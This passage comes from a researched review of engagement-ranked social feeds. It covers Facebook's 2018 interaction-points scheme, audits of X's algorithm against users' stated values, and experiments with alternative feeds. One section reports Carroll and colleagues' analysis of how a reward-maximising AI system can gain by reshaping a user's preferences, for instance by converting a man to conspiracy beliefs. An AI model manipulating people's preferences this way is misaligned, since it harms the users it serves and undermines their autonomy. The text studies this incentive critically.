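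Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, is more confident that behaviour misrepresents people. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, so they are easier to predict. An algorithm trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about those reactions. Lerman recommends asking people directly what they want on reflection, but warns that what people see may gradually change their values. If so, a company that asks will partly be measuring the effects of its own feed.

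### Preferences that a system can change

The two-selves model assumes that users have fixed preferences and form no habits, which its creators list as a limitation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and would give the first exposure a score of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later exposure +100. The total is positive after three exposures, so a system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each exposure will do best by converting him, even if it has no intention to manipulate him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period have the same incentive,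 since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment, after everything the system has shown them.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it fails in other cases. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would steer him back to those beliefs if he started to change his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition would encourage him to become one, and would keep encouraging him after he discovered that he hates being a poet.

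Changing how far ahead the system plans is not enough either. A system that optimises only for the next click will favour clickbait, because it does not account for the trust that clickbait destroys. Planning further ahead takes that loss into account, which was one reason YouTube explored it. But it also gives the system time to benefit from changing people, as it did with Bob.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count, and find that all of them either allow unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, this means the system can only do nothing. Another rule treats one set of preferences as correct, which is in effect what Kleinberg and colleagues do with the reflective self. Carroll and colleagues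 accept that this works if the choice is a good one, but somebody has to make that choice, because the mathematics can't determine which preferences are correct. If the conspiracy theories in Bob's story were exercise classes, the numbers could stay the same and many people would approve of the influence.

These examples are deliberately simple and use invented scores. They prove that such incentives can arise even when designers know everybody's preferences perfectly, but they don't show how often real products change people in this way.

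### What happens when creators adapt

So far the company has chosen from a given supply of content. On most platforms, other people produce that content and adjust it to whatever the ranking algorithm rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models two or more creators who compete to be recommended. Each decides how much to invest in quality and how much to use "gaming tricks" such as clickbait or outrage. Both increase engagement, but tricks require less investment. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and refuse any item that would leave them worse off than not using the platform. One version of the model measures quality by span and tricks by moreishness, which makes it similar to the model of the two selves.

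The main result is that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Suppose that content made with no effort gives a user a utility of 1, that each unit of quality adds 1 and each unit of tricks subtracts 1, and that tricks take no effort. Under engagement ranking, a creator who invests nothing in quality will add one unit of tricks, which reduces the user's utility to zero, the lowest level users will accept. A rival can win by investing half a unit in quality and adding one and a half units of tricks. The rival's content is better made, but the user's utility is still zero because the extra tricks cancel out the improvement. If the platform recommends items at random, neither quality nor tricks give creators an advantage, so they invest in neither and the user's utility stays at 1.

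The result holds when all users have the same tolerance for tricks and content made without effort is already worth something to them. If that content is worth nothing or less, users get zero value from both systems. With two types of user, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random recommendations.

Making tricks harder for creators to use doesn't necessarily help users. When users are alike, the average quality of what they see falls as tricks take more effort, because creators still need the tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. The paper suggests that platforms could make tricks easier by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working them out. That advice depends heavily on the model, and following it without testing would be risky.

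The model also predicts that quality and tricks will appear together, since users only tolerate tricks in content that is otherwise good. A test of this prediction used survey data on 1,730 Twitter users, collected for the comparison of X's feed with what its users say they value. Tweets that readers judged angrier had more likes, but the correlation in the engagement-ranked feed was only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, because tweets may attract them simply by being angry.

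## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

Publishers and political parties have told Facebook that they adjust their posts to its ranking algorithm, as the creators in that last model do. They were responding to a change that Facebook made in January 2018 and presented as good for its users' well-being. Much of what is known about the change's effects comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described some of them in the Wall Street Journal, and *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) described others in the Washington Post. The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, objects to how journalists have interpreted the documents.

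### What Facebook announced

Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that Facebook would also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, such as a friend's request for travel tips or a news article that starts a discussion, and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would take space from posts by publishers and businesses. Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", or posts that goad people into commenting.

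Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that connecting with people goes along with happiness and health, while passively watching videos or reading articles may not. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. A few weeks later, WGBH (2018) quoted him as saying that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively watching.

He said less about the fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, which Hagey and Horwitz found in the documents. People had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, and one data scientist later wrote that the company never worked out why the numbers had dropped. The well-being argument could still have been sincere. An employee in an internal training video connected well-being with keeping users, saying that people would probably leave an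 app that was bad for them. But Facebook had chosen to measure well-being by the number it most wanted to raise.

### How the points worked

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". According to Hagey and Horwitz, a like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", and a reshare without added text were each worth five. A significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

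Suppose the cook posts a recipe for lentil soup, and her neighbour posts that anyone who puts cream in carbonara should be ashamed. The interaction counts in this example are invented.

| Interaction | Points each | Soup recipe | Carbonara post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 40 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 20 |
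| **All interactions** | | **212** | **95** |
| **All points** | | **310** | **815** |

If every interaction counted equally, the soup post would come first by more than two to one. With the 2018 points, the carbonara post comes first by an even larger margin. A comment earns the same 30 points whether it is a cooking tip or an insult. The real algorithm uses predictions instead of counts, but the weights shift its rankings in the same direction.

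The engineers valued reactions above likes because choosing an emoji takes an extra step, which they assumed meant that the post had made a stronger impression. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook also gave very high weights to features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count for as much as 600 times the normal amount, which helped some poor-quality videos spread extremely fast.

A post can make a strong impression on users even if they dislike it. Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once suggested in a public reply that users could press "angry" to show that they disliked something, but this explicit feedback would have led Facebook to show them more of the same.

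### What Facebook's researchers found

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

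Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, also complained to Facebook that autumn that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was doing best. One post about things white people say had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

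Political parties gave similar accounts. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These explanations come from the parties themselves, which may prefer to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics, but this followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could account for much of it.

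If the parties are right, an ordinary A/B test would have missed part of the damage, because users in the test and control groups see posts from the same parties and publishers. When a party writes nastier posts to suit the new algorithm, both groups' feeds get nastier.

The evidence on angry reactions is firmer, because Facebook could count them. Its data scientists found in 2019 that they were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. Critics of the Washington Post's article objected that its headline singled out anger, when every emoji reaction had the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", which gave it far more influence on the feed. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger. In a typical week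 users pressed "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, "angry" would supply less than 2% of the points from these three buttons, but those points went disproportionately to posts that other Facebook teams were trying to suppress.

Those teams usually tried to suppress a harmful post by cutting its score, for example by half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would still appear at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

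### The fixes that Facebook adopted and refused

The company's integrity team, which works on the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed several changes. The table combines the two newspapers' accounts.

| Proposal | What Facebook did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give each emoji reaction its own weight (2019) | Refused to do so worldwide | Caution about distinguishing between emotions |
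| Remove the boost for likely chains of reshares from political and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020 | Tests had reduced the spread of false content |
| Extend this to other topics (April 2020) | Refused a broad launch, but allowed for testing | Possible loss of engagement |
| Cut all emoji reactions to 1.5 likes | Adopted in 2020 | Users disliked getting angry reactions to their posts |
| Cut "angry" to zero | Adopted in September 2020 | It was a poor signal of what users wanted |
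| Give less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts | Expanded tests in August 2021 | For sensitive topics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits |

The second and third rows cover what Facebook called "downstream" interactions. The algorithm raised a post in a user's feed if it predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. The cook might see the carbonara post because her friends' friends were likely to argue about it, even if she had no interest in it. Zuckerberg was willing to test a proposal to improve the feed by removing this boost more widely. But Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote in a memo after their meeting that he wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the measure that was supposed to represent well-being.

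Facebook gradually reduced the weight of the angry reaction from five likes in 2017 to four in 2018, then to one and a half and finally zero in 2020. Some employees had defended the reaction, arguing that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on the site didn't change.

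Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. That seems right for the angry button, but it doesn't show that Facebook could also have removed the boost for reshares without a trade-off. The change also left the larger weights in place. If all 30 reactions to the carbonara post were angry, it would lose 150 of its 815 points and still easily outrank the soup post, as long as comments were still worth 30 points each. In the same round of changes, Facebook did stop counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop was worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

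### Meta's reply

Meta maintains that it made the change for the reason it announced. Dani Lever, a spokesperson, told the Washington Post that the measure was meant to encourage interactions, "particularly conversations, between family and friends", and that the company works to reduce the reach of content that draws a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Andy Stone, another spokesperson, told the Wall Street Journal that a ranking change could not be the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, which is why the integrity team exists.

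Writing for Facebook, Clegg (2021) responded to the newspaper's whole series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He called the claim that Facebook systematically ignores inconvenient research "just plain false", and accused the journalists of choosing quotations that made difficult questions look simple. He also wrote that some proposals have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one doesn't mean the company has stopped looking for improvements.

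Clegg has a point about the documents, since a memo records what one employee or team thought, and newspaper readers see only the parts that journalists selected. The table of fixes also fits his description of a company that weighs proposals and adopts some of them. But his detailed examples concern vaccines and research on well-being, and he doesn't explain why the ranking change was justified despite its drawbacks. The reported dispute between Zuckerberg and the integrity team was about how much engagement Facebook should give up for a less divisive feed, and Clegg's general defence of trade-offs doesn't answer that question.

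### The 2020 election experiments

None of this shows that the feed changed what people believe. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and others, 2023) describes one that randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other main political attitudes didn't measurably differ from those of people who kept the ranked feed.

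A second experiment from the same project removed reshared posts, which Facebook's own researchers had linked to misinformation and toxicity. Users then saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Again, their opinions didn't measurably change.

The results are evidence against the idea that a person's feed quickly changes their politics. They are less relevant to the complaints from Poland and Spain. The participants got a different feed, but parties and publishers were still writing for everyone else's, so the experiments couldn't capture what happens when a whole platform changes its ranking and politicians adapt. Bagchi and others (2024) also pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the comparison probably contained less misinformation than usual.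 The experiments also measured political attitudes, whereas Zuckerberg had promised to improve well-being.

### Lawsuits and the European Commission

The newspaper reports on the leaks also led a group of state attorneys general to investigate Meta, and 29 states sued it in 2023 (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). They alleged that Meta had deliberately designed features of Facebook and Instagram to addict children, had hidden the risks and had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta denied the allegations in court (NPR, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, 2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026, but Meta agreed to settle about a week later, before the jury decided whether the allegations were true.

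JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. The agreement would limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent lifted the limit, and would block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta would also stop push notifications during school hours and limit the display of "like" counts. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the California Attorney General's Office announced it on 26 August. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak, and New Mexico had already won its own case at trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

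In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube, and had failed to warn users of the risks. The jury awarded the plaintiffs $6 million, and both companies have appealed, Scientific American (2026) reports. A second Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection, as Law360 reported in *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled soon afterwards. The states' agreement with Meta leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts unresolved, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

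These cases are mainly about young people who can't stop using an app. Facebook's researchers described a different problem. The 2018 change reduced the time people spent on Facebook but, by the researchers' account, made the content in the feed angrier. A two-hour limit would reduce a teenager's exposure to such a feed, but it wouldn't change how many points the ranking system gives an angry comment.

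The European Union's case concerns the ranking more directly. On 10 July 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the Commission names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and faults Meta for not properly assessing the risks to users' physical and mental well-being. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". The article describes the legal basis as open to challenge. The finding carries no penalty, and Meta can defend itself before the Commission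 makes a final decision. The Commission made a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026.

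## X's feed compared with what its users say they value

The leaked Facebook documents record what employees could measure inside the company. Outside researchers can also audit a ranking algorithm if users let them collect their feeds. X, called Twitter until July 2023, suits such audits because it has two feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user has chosen, while "For You" shows posts the ranking algorithm selects, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Two audits compared feeds like these with what users said they wanted or valued. Researchers asked people about individual tweets in the first audit and about what matters to them in life in the second.

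### Twitter's ranking and a chronological feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times, and completed 1,730 usable surveys.

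The earlier preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the exact questions. Participants rated how angry, anxious, happy or sad each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also placed it between "Far left" and "Far right", said whether it made them feel better or worse about people on each side, and judged whether its author was attacking the opposing side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering "Yes", "Indifferent" or "No".

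The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' results varied in the chronological feed. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
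| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 | – |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

About 8.5% of tweets in the chronological feed attacked the opposing side, compared with 11.6% in the algorithm's feed. That is an increase of more than a third, although most tweets in both feeds contained no such attacks.

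Readers of the tweets the algorithm chose felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because a company wants people to come back.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to what users want. People liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets modestly less than those in the chronological feed. If "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as −1, the algorithm's political tweets scored 0.47 on average and the chronological ones 0.52. So participants usually accepted the political tweets the algorithm chose, but simply taking the newest worked better. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The result fits the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, though the study didn't test that explanation directly.

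The participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. They may also have tired of answering questions about 20 tweets, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' content, so the participants' own politics are less likely to explain the findings on anger and hostility.

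### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a feed based on stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets each person had rated highest, out of about 20, and broke ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

However, the fall in hostility was one-sided. If the cook from the earlier examples is left-wing, her feed might contain two tweets attacking the right and two attacking the left. If she says "Yes" to the attacks on the right and "No" to the attacks on the left, a feed built from her answers will have half as much hostility but just as many attacks on her opponents. Roughly the same thing happened in the study, where almost all the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side and tweets from the other side.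 After reading the feed built from their answers, readers' opinions of the two sides didn't differ measurably from their opinions after reading the algorithm's selection.

Asking people to reflect on what they want to see therefore doesn't necessarily add more posts from other groups to their feeds. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own group more deliberately in politics than with race or religion.

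The simulation also had very few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. In a second version, the researchers broke ties by putting less hostile tweets first. Ties were common because there were only three possible answers, so this small change reduced hostility sharply. Readers also didn't see more from their own side than in the other feeds. But the improvement came partly from the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad, not only from what users had asked for.

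### Schwartz's basic values and the For You feed

Someone's opinion of a tweet is narrower than their values. To measure values, researchers often use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives. Almost everyone cares about most of these goals to some extent, but people rank them differently. The current version of the scheme has 19 values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. They are sorted into four clusters, which are grouped as either individualist or collectivist.

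Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the scheme to audit X in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, 2026). They recruited 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values and installed a browser extension that collected both feeds. An AI model trained on human judgments scored each post on the values it expressed. A post about looking after a sick neighbour, for example, might score highly on caring.

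The researchers then estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post from a followed account. In the table, a positive number means the algorithm promoted posts expressing those values, and a negative number means it demoted them.

| Cluster | Group | Examples | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Collectivist | Tradition, obeying rules, a secure society | +0.133 |
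| Openness to change | Individualist | Independence, new experiences | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Individualist | Achievement, power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Collectivist | Caring, dependability, protecting nature | −0.054 |

"Conservation" here means preserving the social order, while protecting nature belongs to self-transcendence.

The researchers then compared these results with what each participant valued, using a rank correlation. This is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

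| Participants' values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the ranking promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What the ranking promotes (replication) | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| What they think the ranking promotes | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

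People in both parties followed accounts whose posts broadly reflected their values, but X's algorithm tended to promote posts that reflected those values less. The average correlation across all participants was −0.15. Democrats had a clear mismatch in both the main study and the replication. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both studies, positive in one and negative in the other. Participants noticed some of the difference between the parties, but thought the ranking suited them better than it did.

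A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it describes what the ranking promotes, not the resulting feed. If the ranking starts with posts that match a user's values fairly well and slightly favours those that match less, the feed may still match those values to some extent. The analysis also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which make up part of the For You feed.

An earlier study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, seems to point the other way. It found that Twitter showed left-leaning users more from like-minded accounts. For users on the far left, it amplified tweets from far-left accounts by about 22% (plausible range 5% to 43%). Both results can be true if the algorithm favours accounts that share a user's politics but picks their posts about crime and disorder over their posts about helping people. X's algorithm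 may also have changed between the two audits.

### Replies to posts that users dislike

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause much of the mismatch. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like.

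Suppose the cook follows an animal charity and her neighbour. She likes 20 of the charity's posts, then writes an angry reply to the neighbour's complaint about vegan school lunches. If one reply counts as much as 27 likes, the algorithm will rate the argument as more interesting to her than all 20 charity posts. It will then show her more complaints, and her replies to those will bring still more. In a sense, she was acting on her values when she objected, but the algorithm wrongly treated her objection as a request for more, much as Facebook did with angry reactions.

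There is little direct evidence for this cycle. The analysis of participants' own behaviour covers 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours. Only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, which the researchers then divided by party. They didn't change anybody's feed or follow participants long enough to see whether replying to a post led to more posts like it in their feed. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger experiment to test the explanation.

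The researchers seem to have compared everyone with a single estimate of what the ranking promotes, so the party gap also has a simpler possible explanation. If the algorithm favours posts about tradition and order for all users, it will suit Republicans better even if it learns nothing from Democrats' replies. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that the cause could be the amount of right-wing content on X or a difference in how the two parties' supporters react, but declined to speculate further.

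Stanford's news article about the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This claim goes further than the paper, in which likes and reposts make up most of the engagement and both fit users' values fairly well.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed part of the explanation in a reply to the 404 Media article. He said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", or posts designed to make people angry, and that angry replies led people to see more of it. He added that X had recently given predicted replies 15 times more weight on friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X hasn't published data to support that figure, but if he is right, the 2024 results no longer describe the current feed.

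### Whether people mean what they say

Both audits rely on what people say about themselves, and people may describe themselves as kinder or more serious than they are. Economists have often trusted behaviour over surveys for this reason.

The correlations in Epstein and colleagues' table are some evidence that people's stated values are more than an attempt to look good. If they were only that, they would be unlikely to match the accounts people follow and the posts they like. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may also follow accounts and repost to make a good impression.

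In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to observe both what people engage with and what they say they want. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources, but hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with unreliable ones.

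The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news despite giving that kind of post one coin or none. To reduce the temptation to give flattering answers, they asked each person to build a feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Most put accuracy and a balance of views ahead of entertainment. Their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

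Because people often choose more responsibly for others than for themselves, the feeds participants built for an imaginary user may show what they think a young person ought to read. The researchers also left out people without a gap, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is. Four of the 20 participants built something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company wants people to stay on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy news but didn't know which sources to trust.

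Better evidence would come from giving people what they say they want and asking them about it afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But with the second kind, they felt their time was better spent and said they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. That is hard to explain if their ideals were only for show, although people who say they would pay don't always do so.

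### Whether the feed does lasting harm

The audits also don't show that the feed causes lasting harm. A tweet that makes someone angry may have no effect on them the next day, and Milli and colleagues accept that the changes they measured may not last. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, three months with a chronological feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

That result may partly reflect what the experiment changed. In a 2023 experiment on X, taking people off the algorithmic feed also had little effect on their views or whom they followed. But Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers concluded the algorithm can shape political attitudes, and that its effects persist after it is switched off. People may keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. If so, the "chronological" feeds in both audits already reflect some of the algorithm's past influence, and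 the audits could understate that influence.

Experiments that make feeds less hostile have found small changes in how people feel about their political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reordered people's feeds on X for ten days. Reducing their exposure to hostile political content improved their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

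Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Some kept their usual feeds, and others got one of five alternatives, which made changes such as promoting compassionate posts or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as the gap has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes.

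But the alternatives had no measurable effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The software only worked on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. As in the 2020 Facebook experiments, politicians and publishers also had no reason to adapt their posts. Still, these results give little reason to expect a less hostile feed to make people noticeably happier.

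A trial on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, measured what people believe about one another. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by expected engagement, one showed the newest first, and a "diversified" feed reduced the influence of a small number of extreme and very active users.

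Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently from the other groups. After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

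It is less clear why the diversified feed was calmer. According to the university, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. But Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Northwestern's business school, describes it as only reducing the visibility of overactive accounts, without judging content. If the feed did filter toxic posts, people would be expected to see fewer of them. Either way, the finding on enjoyment suggests that people didn't miss the posts the feed removed. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may enjoy arguments less than those who stayed on X.

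### The risk of an echo chamber

A feed matched to users' values could show them too little that they dislike, even if engagement ranking has the opposite problem. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything fits the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". This is a practical concern because Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have already built controls that rank posts by the values a user chooses. The best evidence for the concern is Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, which removed tweets from the other side.

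Kim and colleagues found less cause for concern. The feeds their participants built were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, and several people deliberately placed left-wing and right-wing sources next to each other. But the researchers had supplied a balanced set of 15 posts, and participants were choosing for someone else. In Milli and colleagues' study, people judged individual tweets for their own feeds and favoured their own side, which they could do while still wanting variety in principle.

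How a company defines a match with users' values also matters. Epstein and colleagues count a post as a match if it expresses something the user cares about. But someone who cares about protecting nature may benefit more from reading a good argument for a new motorway through a forest than from seeing another photograph of the trees. Epstein suspects that many people want to see a range of views, but this isn't one of the 19 values.

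A company could add variety whether or not users ask for it, but users may not enjoy the result. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, two of the five alternatives accounted for most of the decline in users' experiences. One added news from a range of sources, and the other showed posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Adding news was also one of only two alternatives that, taken individually, clearly reduced hostility between the parties.

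## Feeds that users steer with stated values or written requests

A feed can also rank posts by what people say they want, so there is less need to guess from their behaviour. Researchers have built a system that lets X users choose how much caring, tradition or achievement they see, and since late 2025 Meta has let people tell Instagram, Threads and Facebook which topics they want. These controls can only help if people can describe what they want, the system follows the request, and the resulting feed is good for them. Most evidence so far concerns whether the system follows the request.

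### Ranking posts by a user's values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reorders a person's For You feed on X according to Schwartz's 19 values.

First, a language model, GPT-4o, scores each post on every value, from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). It receives the post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two examples the researchers labelled by hand. The researchers checked its scores against 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. The model's score was 0.95 points from the people's average, while a single person's score was typically 1.07 points from the average of the others. The model is therefore about as reliable as one human labeller, but an error of nearly a point can easily change which of two similar posts ranks higher.

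Next, the system stores the user's priorities as a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. A positive weight moves posts that express the value up the feed, and a negative weight moves them down. The weights came from a 57-question survey in one experiment and from sliders in another.

Finally, the system combines the labels with the weights:

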